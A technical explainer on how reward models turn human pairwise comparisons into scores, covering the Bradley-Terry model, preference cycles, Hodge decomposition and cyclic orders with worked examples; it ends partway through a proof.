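# Cyclic orders and intransitive human preferences in reward modelling

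## How do human comparisons become a reward score?

Reward modelling is a machine-learning technique that turns human judgements into a number a computer can optimise. People compare outputs, usually two answers from a language model to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model then scores answers in place of people while the language model trains. Reward modelling is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots follow instructions.

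Most reward models are scalar reward models, which give each response to a prompt a single number, with higher numbers for preferred responses. These numbers rank the responses from best to worst, but human preferences do not always fit a ranking. A group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are called intransitive, and no assignment of single numbers can reproduce them.

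### Collecting the comparisons

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, taking about three to five seconds per pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for training the reward model. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare. The researchers left out pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

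OpenAI extended the method to instruction-following language models with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ranking saves time, but a single ranking cannot contain a loop, even if the same rater would have produced one when judging the pairs separately. Any loop in this data must come from combining several rankings.

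Two of these contractors agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time, so their rankings did differ. Disagreement alone does not create a loop, but the group example below depends on it.

Other projects use graded scales. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Almost everyone then reduces the rating to a chosen response and a rejected one. A typical dataset is therefore a list of triplets, each containing a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

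### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Reward models use the natural logarithm of the strength as the score r, which can be any number, positive or negative:

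```
P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
                    = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

The formula is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B). A gap of one point means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points means 88%. Because only the gaps matter, adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and set it so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average.

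The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, this layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and response and computes a single number from it. Training adjusts the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

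```
loss = -ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)
     = -ln [ 1 / (1 + e^-(r(chosen) - r(rejected))) ]
```

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 66.8%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.668 = 0.40. If the rater chooses B, it is −ln 0.332 = 1.10. Training then adjusts the scores in proportion to the predicted probability of the choice the rater didn't make. That probability is 0.332 if the rater chose A, in which case the gap widens, and 0.668 if the rater chose B, in which case the gap narrows or reverses.

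If two-thirds of many raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is also two-thirds, which happens when A's score is ln 2, or about 0.693, higher than the other response's. The score gap therefore reflects how often raters chose one response over the other, but not necessarily how strongly any of them preferred it. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that minimising this loss recovers the true choice probabilities when some set of scores can reproduce them all, and otherwise finds the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation to them.

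To test how well reward models predict the choices of people they weren't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had been trained on. The held-out figure is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

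### Training the language model on the scores

The last stage drops the human raters. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

```
average reward - β × KL(trained model, starting model)
```

The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the model it started as. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for responses have moved from those of the starting model, and the constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards odd responses that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

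At this stage the language model learns only from the scores, not the comparisons, so it cannot learn any pattern that the scores leave out. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. This method has the same problem because it still assumes that human preferences follow Bradley-Terry, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

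### Why a score implies a ranking

Economists call a number that stands for how much someone wants a thing its utility. Two versions of the idea lie behind reward models.

Linear utility scores a response by multiplying each of its feature values by a fixed weight and adding the results. If accuracy has weight 2 and brevity has weight 1, a response with accuracy 3 and brevity 1 scores 7, and it beats a response with accuracy 1 and brevity 4, which scores 6. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes this as projecting the responses onto a single direction. Its smallest example has three responses with one feature each, at values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest, a negative weight reverses that order, and no weight produces the other four of the six possible rankings. Linear utility therefore always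 gives a ranking, possibly with ties, but often cannot give the desired one.

A reward model built on a neural network is more flexible because it learns its own features, though its last layer is still typically a weighted sum of them. Better features can let the model represent more rankings, but it still gives each response a single number, so its scores always put the responses in an order and cannot form a cycle.

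Random utility models add random error to each option's score. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two things perceives each with some error and picks whichever seems greater at that moment. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows which models result from different kinds of error. Errors that follow the normal bell curve give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, give Bradley-Terry exactly. Theoretical work usually interprets RLHF in terms of random utility. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward function as generally the random utility model that best fits the human comparisons.

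In these models, noise makes single choices unpredictable but cannot create a loop in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Each response's error comes independently from the same distribution, so the difference between two errors is as likely to favour one response as the other. The response with the higher underlying score therefore wins more than half the time, and ranking responses by which one usually wins gives the same order as ranking them by score. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger property that holds across this family: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps are log-odds and add up, so the first two rates determine the third exactly. If A beats B and B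 beats C two-thirds of the time each, A beats C with log-odds of 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, or 80% of the time.

All this depends on the errors being independent and alike. Without that condition, random utility no longer guarantees a ranking.

### Transitivity, cycles and tournaments

A preference is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used transitivity and other axioms to prove that a single utility function can represent a rational person's preferences. Lambert writes that RLHF relies on their theorem to justify a scalar reward, but argues that essentially none of the theorem's axioms hold for raters' preferences.

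The smallest failure of transitivity is a preference cycle of three responses, in which the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A tournament is a record of which item wins in each pair from a set. The name comes from sports in which every team plays every other team and no match ends in a draw. Three responses make three pairs, so there are eight possible tournaments on them. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A group of raters produces a tournament by majority vote if no vote ties. The tournament leaves out the margins, so a win with 51% of the votes is recorded the same way as a win with 99%.

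### Four responses, one cycle

A preference cycle does not require anyone to be confused. In a construction named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, every person has a perfectly good ranking and the group still goes round in a loop. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply it to reward models. Take three responses, A, B and C, and three groups of raters of equal size:

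| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Two-thirds of the raters hold each preference, which gives it a log-odds of 0.693. As Xiao and colleagues observe, a scalar reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

The example also shows why the errors in a random utility model have to be independent. Suppose each rater gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Each response then averages 2 points. If the points for A and B varied independently, A and B would win equally often. But they vary together, because the raters who give B one point all give A two, so A beats B in two of the three groups.

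Now add a fourth response, D, which is plainly worse. In each group 88% of the raters put D last and the remaining 12% put it first, without changing the order of the other three. D then loses to each of A, B and C with log-odds of 2. The log-odds of preferring the response in the row to the response in the column are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 2 |
| B | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 2 |
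| C | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Scores can easily represent the last column of this table, because D needs only a number well below the others. But no set of scores can express the loop among A, B and C, so a fitted score gives the three equal values, even though raters prefer A to B by two to one. What kind of structure could represent both the loop and D's position below all three?

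## What does a single score lose when preferences form a cycle?

A score fitted to the four responses puts D last and leaves A, B and C tied. How serious that is depends on whether a developer needs the scores to reproduce how often raters choose each response, or only to put the preferred response of each pair higher. Bradley-Terry can get the order right even when it fails to reproduce the frequencies. But when most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can do either.

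### Adding up the log-odds around a loop

Start at A and go round the loop, adding the log-odds of preferring each response to the next. The total is the cycle sum. For A, B and C it comes to 0.693 + 0.693 + 0.693 = 2.079, or 3 ln 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model the total is always zero, because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

```
[r(A) - r(B)] + [r(B) - r(C)] + [r(C) - r(A)] = 0
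```

One triple with a nonzero cycle sum is therefore enough to rule Bradley-Terry out. The converse also holds. If the cycle sum is zero for every triple, some set of scores reproduces all the log-odds exactly. To build the scores, pick any response as a reference, say D, and set its score to zero. Give every other response X the score L(X,D), the log-odds of preferring X to D. Now take any two responses X and Y. Their cycle sum with D is zero, and reversing a pair flips the sign of its log-odds, so

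```
L(X,Y) + L(Y,D) + L(D,X) = 0
L(X,Y) = L(X,D) - L(Y,D) = r(X) - r(Y)
```

The last line is the Bradley-Terry model. A different reference would only add a constant to every score. On the four responses, this method gives A, B and C a score of 2 each. It then predicts log-odds of zero between A and B, but the true value is 0.693.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that the same reasoning applies to prices. When people swap goods directly, one list of prices can explain every exchange rate if trading apples for bread, bread for cheese and cheese for apples always returns the number of apples you started with, but not if a trader can end up with more.

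Checking triples is enough only if raters have compared every pair. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every fully compared triple adds up to zero, but the loop through all six does not. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that, as long as the comparisons link all the responses, Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop, whatever its length. The proof scores each response by adding up the log-odds along a path to the reference response. If every loop adds up to zero, all paths from a given response to the reference give the same total.

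### The same test on single votes

The cycle sum also has a meaning for individual votes. Ask three raters, each chosen at random, to judge one pair apiece. Their votes can form a loop in two directions: A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse. Write a, b and c for the strengths of the three responses, as in the original form of the Bradley-Terry model. The probabilities of the two loops are

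```
a/(a+b) × b/(b+c) × c/(c+a)     A over B, B over C, C over A
b/(a+b) × c/(b+c) × a/(c+a)     B over A, C over B, A over C
```

Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of the cycle are equally likely because their probabilities have the same numerator, abc, and the same denominator. But in the example with A, B and C, one direction has probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, and the other has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%. The ratio is 8, and ln 8 is 2.079, which equals the cycle sum. For any triple, the cycle sum is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

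A loop in the votes is therefore not evidence against Bradley-Terry on its own, because three equally good responses would produce one a quarter of the time by chance. Only loops that run in one direction more often than the other count as evidence, and measuring that imbalance requires repeated votes on the same three responses. It also requires different raters for the three pairs, because each rater in the example has a consistent ranking.

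### Preferences can be transitive without being additive

The cycle sum can be nonzero even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but each pair has log-odds of 0.405, so the cycle sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405. Under Bradley-Terry, given the first two preferences, raters would prefer A to C 69% of the time.

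Replacing the logistic curve with another one would not help. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so any model in which a larger gap means a higher probability must predict more than 0.6 for that pair.

Yet this triple still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which random utility models guarantee. This means that A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) also describes two weaker grades. The moderate grade only requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the smaller of the two rates, and the weak grade only requires A to beat C at least half the time. Additive log-odds are a stricter requirement than any of the three.

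The practical damage in this case is small. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 57%, 57% and 63% instead of 60% each. The fit gets the order right, and its average loss is about 0.002 higher than that of the true probabilities.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that, of any two responses, the one most raters prefer has the higher score. They prove that, if no vote ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle clearly makes such scores impossible. If there is no cycle, we can start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it without ever returning to an earlier response, so we eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it and repeat the process with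 the rest, assigning a lower score each time.

They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle. If W beats Y, then W, Y and Z form one. The same argument works for longer cycles, so a search for majority cycles only has to check triples.

### A good ranking that Bradley-Terry misses

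Training can fail to find correctly ordered scores even when they exist. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this for the Elo score, the chess rating, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula. In its example with three players, the first narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third heavily. The first player should rank highest, followed by the second and then the third, yet for a wide range of win probabilities the fitted Elo score puts the second player on top.

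Suppose the first player beats each opponent 55% of the time and the second beats the third 90% of the time. When every pair plays equally often, the best fit makes each player's predicted total of wins match the actual total. Players with higher totals therefore get higher scores:

| Player | Beats first | Beats second | Beats third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
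| Second | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.55 |

The second player gets a higher score by winning heavily against a weak opponent. The fit predicts that the second player beats the first 59% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. More data would not correct the error, because the table already contains the exact probabilities.

A reward model can make the same mistake. If raters slightly prefer A to both B and C, but strongly prefer B to C, the model may score B above A. Other scores would have given the right order, so the error comes from the additive model and the mix of comparisons.

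### What a majority cycle costs

When the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, three of the six possible rankings follow the direction of the cycle, such as A above B above C. These rankings agree with the majority on two of the three pairs, and the other three agree on only one. Any ranking, and therefore any scalar reward model, can agree with the majority on at most two-thirds of the pairs.

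The gap is narrower on individual votes. Predicting the majority choice for each pair matches 66.7% of votes. The ranking A, B, C matches two-thirds of the votes on two pairs and one-third on the last, or 55.6% overall.

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score instead of choosing one of these rankings. Each response beats one rival two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so their total wins are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Predicting the true probabilities would still give a loss of 0.637 nats, because individual votes are unpredictable. The tie adds 0.057 nats per comparison, about 26 times the excess loss in the transitive example with three probabilities of 0.6.

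The extra loss from the tie depends heavily on the size of the majorities. It would be only 0.005 nats if 55% of raters supported each step of the loop, but 0.368 nats if 90% did. The extra loss also depends on the rest of the data. Bradley-Terry fits D's three comparisons exactly, so the average extra loss in the example falls to 0.028 nats over all six pairs.

Bertrand and colleagues measured a similar loss in artificial games. They blended an additive game with a fully cyclic one, hid a fifth of the match-ups and used Elo scores to predict them. The mean squared error was nearly zero for the additive game. It rose to 0.010 when the cyclic game supplied a quarter of the log-odds and to 0.079 when the game was entirely cyclic. An error of 0.079 means a typical prediction was off by about 28 percentage points.

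### Splitting preferences into a score part and a cyclic part

Most sets of preferences have both an additive part and a cyclic part. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues brought to ranking from geometry, separates the two. The log-odds for each pair are expressed as a difference of scores plus a remainder, using the scores that minimize the sum of the squared remainders.

When raters have compared every pair, the calculation is easy: each response's score is the average of its row in the log-odds table, including the zero for its comparison with itself. A's score is (0 + 0.693 − 0.693 + 2) / 4 = 0.5, and B and C get the same. D's is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 0) / 4 = −1.5. Subtracting the score differences leaves the cyclic part:

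| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B over C | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C over A | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Here the score part contains only D's position below the others, and the cyclic part contains the loop. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The squared score parts total 12 and the squared cyclic parts total 1.44, so the cyclic share is 1.44 / 13.44, or about 11%. If raters had skipped some pairs, the remainder could also include longer loops that don't show up in any triple, as in the six-item example.

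Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to check whether a ranking is reliable. In one of their examples, food lovers may not agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them may prefer the second group to the first. A ranking would then be reliable between the groups but not within them.

The cyclic share, however, depends on how far apart the other responses are. If D lost with log-odds of 4 instead of 2, the share would drop to 3% even though the loop had not changed. A cyclic part also does not prove that there is a majority cycle, since the transitive triple with three probabilities of 0.6 has a cyclic share of 11%.

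The absolute size of the cyclic part is more useful for estimating the loss. Xing proves that, when the log-odds are small, the best score loses about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part, in nats per comparison. For A, B and C, that formula gives 0.060, close to the exact loss of 0.057.

Fitting Bradley-Terry to votes does not in general recover the score part of the decomposition, as Okahara and colleagues warn. The decomposition minimises squared errors in log-odds, while Bradley-Terry training compares probabilities, which change little at the extremes. The two methods agree on the four responses because of the symmetry among A, B and C, but in other cases they can disagree even about which item is best. Suppose the first of three players beats both others 70% of the time and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit correctly ranks the first player highest,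 while the Hodge scores rank the second player highest.

### Can better features remove the loss?

A reward model computes its scores from learned features, together called an embedding, so two responses with identical features must get identical scores. This gives the model a second way to fail, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how it interacts with cycles.

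They start from the excess loss, which is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the true probabilities. Then they imagine merging all the responses that the features cannot separate and averaging the raters' probabilities over each merged group. The excess loss splits exactly in two:

```
excess loss = average KL(true, merged) + average KL(merged, predicted)
            = embedding loss           + agreement cost
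```

The embedding loss is the information that merging destroys. The agreement cost is the distance between the merged probabilities and the closest probabilities the scores can produce.

Their example uses the same two-thirds loop, with features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) for the three responses. A model that uses only the first feature merges the first and third responses. One of these beats the second response two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time, so the merged group beats it exactly half the time. This removes the cycle, and equal scores fit the merged preferences perfectly, but the embedding loss is 0.057 nats for each comparison between different responses. A model that uses both features keeps the responses separate and has no embedding loss, but the cycle returns and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats, so the total loss is the same.

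Dong and colleagues also prove a minimum for the agreement cost:

```
agreement cost ≥ 1/18 × average of [ κ × (cycle sum)² ]
```

The average is over three responses drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The weight κ is p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair of the three, where p is the merged probability. The proof assumes that the model's predicted probabilities are no more extreme than the merged ones. For the two-thirds loop, κ is 2/9 and the squared cycle sum is 4.32. Only 2/9 of random draws contain three different responses, and the others have a cycle sum of zero, so the lower bound on the extra loss is 0.012 nats. The actual extra loss, counting pairs in the same way, is 0.038 nats. The bound is loose here, but it shows that the extra loss cannot reach zero while the cycle remains.

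As the features become richer, the embedding loss shrinks and more cycles can appear. Dong and colleagues conclude that this creates a tradeoff for reward models, and that the best number of features depends on the dataset. They tested this on simulated raters and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). For the real datasets, they converted the text into features with pretrained language encoders and fitted a score at each embedding size.

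On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, though for MT-Bench, the only dataset with chatbot responses, the paper says only that this "may be" the case. The paper plots the curves without giving values, so it is unclear how much an intermediate size helps.

There is also reason to doubt that richer features themselves raise the total. If a larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made, as the theory assumes, it allows every score the smaller one allowed, so the lowest possible loss on the same comparisons cannot go up. A minimum in the middle must come from something else, such as a fit that stopped short of the best scores, or real embeddings that do not meet the assumption. It is safer to conclude that better features stop helping at some point. Once they separate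 A, B and C, no additional feature can reduce the 0.057 nats that the loop adds to the loss.

### When raters overlook the difference that matters

The loop among A, B and C came from groups of raters with different rankings. Xing shows that cycle sums can also become nonzero when raters share the same values but pay more attention to some differences than to others. A factual error buried in a fluent answer may matter a great deal and still be hard to notice. In Xing's model,

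```
observed log-odds = default + attention × considered gap
```

The considered gap is the difference in value a rater would see after considering all the relevant information. Attention is a multiplier that can vary from pair to pair. The default covers habits such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format.

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry still works, because all the gaps shrink or grow together. Uneven attention can cause serious trouble. In Xing's main example the considered values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and there are no defaults. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

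| Pair | Considered gap | Attention | Observed log-odds | Raters choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority picks the better response in every pair, and both the raters' considered ranking and their votes put A first. But when each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry score puts B above A. As in the three-player game, this happens because B beats C so heavily that it collects more wins in total than A. The cycle sum is 2.0, almost as large as in the real loop, even though there is no majority cycle.

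Collecting more votes of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading probabilities. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. An even split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that raters missed an important difference. Even when attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to establish which response is better.

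Recording response times as well as choices may help. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried only 0.0001 bits per trial about the size of the difference, while response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experiment tested perception rather than preference, but annotation platforms could record response times too.

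Xing looked for cycles in human preferences using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic share of the squared log-odds was 4.2%. Votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model had an average cyclic share of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and a share as high as 4.2% was unlikely under that model (p = 0.008). The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

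These votes are hard to reconcile with a single score per model, but the loss is small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates it at 0.0013 bits per vote, or 0.0009 nats, about a sixtieth of the loss in the two-thirds loop. Limited attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from different people and prompts can also create a cyclic part. The test also compared whole language models across many prompts, so the cyclic part could be larger or smaller among responses to a single prompt.

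## What is a cyclic order, and what does it say about two responses?

A ranking puts responses in a line, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A circle can, because moving forward from A leads to B, then C, then A again. Mathematicians call an arrangement of items around a circle a cyclic order. A cyclic order contains no information about which of two responses raters prefer, even though it looks well suited to a preference cycle.

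### The four axioms

A clock's hand keeps going around, reaching 5 after 3 and 3 after 5, so neither number comes first. Haar (2016), in *Cyclic Ordering through Partial Orders*, makes the same point about repeating processes. Every event in the loop precedes every other, so knowing that one event precedes another doesn't tell us which way the loop runs.

With three hours there is something to record. Going clockwise from 12, you always reach 4 before 8. A cyclic order therefore consists of statements about three items at a time. The notation [a, b, c] means that, going forward from a, you reach b before c. These statements must satisfy four axioms:

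| Axiom | Rule | On a clock face |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclicity | If [a, b, c], then [b, c, a] | From 12 you reach 4 before 8, so from 4 you reach 8 before 12 |
| Asymmetry | If [a, b, c], then not [c, b, a] | From 12 you reach 4 before 8, so from 8 you do not reach 4 before 12 |
| Transitivity | If [a, b, c] and [a, c, d], then [a, b, d] | From 12 you reach 4 before 8, and 8 before 10, so you reach 4 before 10 |
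| Connectedness | For any three different items, [a, b, c] or [c, b, a] | From 2 you do not reach 11 before 5, so from 5 you reach 11 before 2 |

The mathematician Edward Huntington published several lists of axioms for cyclic order in 1916 and 1924. The four axioms in the table are the usual modern version.

### Bending a line and cutting a circle

You can turn any ranking into a cyclic order by joining its ends. The ranking A, B, C, D becomes a circle on which A comes after D, and the only information lost is which item came first.

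You can turn a circle back into a ranking by choosing a starting item s and listing the others in the order you reach them, so that x comes before y if [s, x, y]. The axioms guarantee that this list is a ranking. With s fixed, the transitivity axiom becomes ordinary transitivity: if x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z. The other three axioms ensure that exactly one of x and y comes first.

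A circle of n items can be cut at n different points, each giving a different ranking. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 rankings in total, and joining the ends of each ranking gives exactly one circle, so there are n!/n = (n − 1)! cyclic orders. *Transitive oriented 3-Hypergraphs of cyclic orders* (Garcia-Colin, Montejano and colleagues, 2012) treats a full cyclic order as equivalent to a set of rankings that differ only by rotation.

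The three groups of raters in the earlier majority cycle hold such a set of rankings: (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B). These are the three ways to cut one circle, so the groups differ only in which response they rank first.

### What a circle records about two, three and four items

The counts show how much information a cyclic order holds:

| Items | Rankings | Cyclic orders | Triples of items | Ways to give every triple a direction |
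|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 24 | 10 | 1,024 |

Two items have two possible rankings but only one cyclic order, because A followed by B is the same arrangement on a circle as B followed by A. The cyclic order of a set of responses alone gives no basis for preferring A to B or B to A. A reward model can use a cyclic order only with an added rule that turns it into choices.

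Three items have two cyclic orders, one for each direction of travel. Both satisfy the axioms, so a single triple can never violate them. Restrictions first appear with four items, where only 6 of the 16 ways to direct the four triples give a cyclic order. For example, [A, B, C], [A, C, D] and [A, D, B] cannot all hold. Cutting the circle at A should leave a ranking of the other three items, but these statements form a loop, with B before C, C before D and D before B.

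Rankings work the same way with one item fewer. Any result for two responses fits a ranking, and the first conflict appears at three.

### Reading preference cycles as directed triples

Comparisons supply some triples indirectly. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can record this as [A, B, C], where each response beats the next one around the circle. A cycle in the other direction becomes [C, B, A]. If the majority ranks the three responses consistently, the comparisons give no triple.

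A partial cyclic order is a relation that satisfies the first three axioms but may leave some triples without a direction. Haar gives the example of a repeating process in which b and u both happen between a and c, but in no fixed order relative to each other.

The preference cycles of any tournament form a partial cyclic order. Cyclicity holds because a loop is the same wherever you start. Asymmetry holds because [A, B, C] requires A to beat B, while [C, B, A] requires B to beat A. Transitivity applies only when [A, B, C] and [A, C, D] are both true. The first requires C to beat A and the second requires A to beat C, so they can't both be true, and transitivity is never violated.

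This result is weaker than it sounds. Even a tournament decided by coin flips passes the test, so passing it is no evidence that preferences have a circular structure. The fourth axiom, connectedness, is the demanding one, and preference cycles alone almost never satisfy it. The number of cycles in a tournament depends only on how many opponents each item beats. If item i beats s(i) others, then, according to *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023),

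```
number of cycles = n(n-1)(n-2)/6 - sum of s(i)(s(i)-1)/2
```

The first term counts all triples, and the second counts the consistent ones, because each consistent triple has one item that beats the other two. In the four-response example, A, B and C each beat two others and D beats none, so the number of cycles is 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

The same work gives the largest possible number of cycles as (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd. Five items can have at most 5 cycles among their 10 triples, and nine items can have at most 30 among their 84. This maximum share falls towards a quarter as n grows, so when a large set is placed on a full circle, at least about three-quarters of the triples must get their direction from something other than a preference cycle.

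### Completing the circle

Sometimes the missing directions are easy to fill in. In the four-response example, the only cycle is [A, B, C], so D can go into any of the three gaps. All three resulting circles are compatible with that cycle, but none shows that D loses to all three other responses.

Larger sets allow many more circles, even when the order of some triples is fixed. Ramassamy (2017), in *Extensions of partial cyclic orders, Euler numbers and multidimensional boustrophedons*, counts the circles of numbered items in which every three consecutive numbers appear in forward order. With 12 items, this rule fixes ten triples, from [1, 2, 3] to [10, 11, 12], and leaves 353,792 of the 39,916,800 possible circles.

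In other cases, no circle fits all the triples. *Partial and complete cyclic orders* (Megiddo, 1976) gives an example with 13 items and 16 triples that satisfies the three axioms of a partial cyclic order but cannot be extended to a full one. A full order would have to contain either [a, b, c] or its opposite, [a, c, b], and both lead to a contradiction.

To see why, note that [x, y, z] and [x, z, w] together put four items in the order x, y, z, w around the circle, which also gives [y, z, w]. Start by assuming [a, b, c], and combine it with eight of Megiddo's triples in turn:

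```
[a,b,c] and [a,c,d] give [b,c,d]
[b,c,d] and [b,d,e] give [c,d,e]
[c,d,e] and [c,e,f] give [d,e,f]
[d,e,f] and [d,f,g] give [e,f,g]
[e,f,g] and [e,g,h] give [f,g,h]
[f,g,h] and [f,h,a] give [g,h,a]
[g,h,a] and [g,a,c] give [h,a,c]
[h,a,c] and [h,c,b] give [a,c,b]
```

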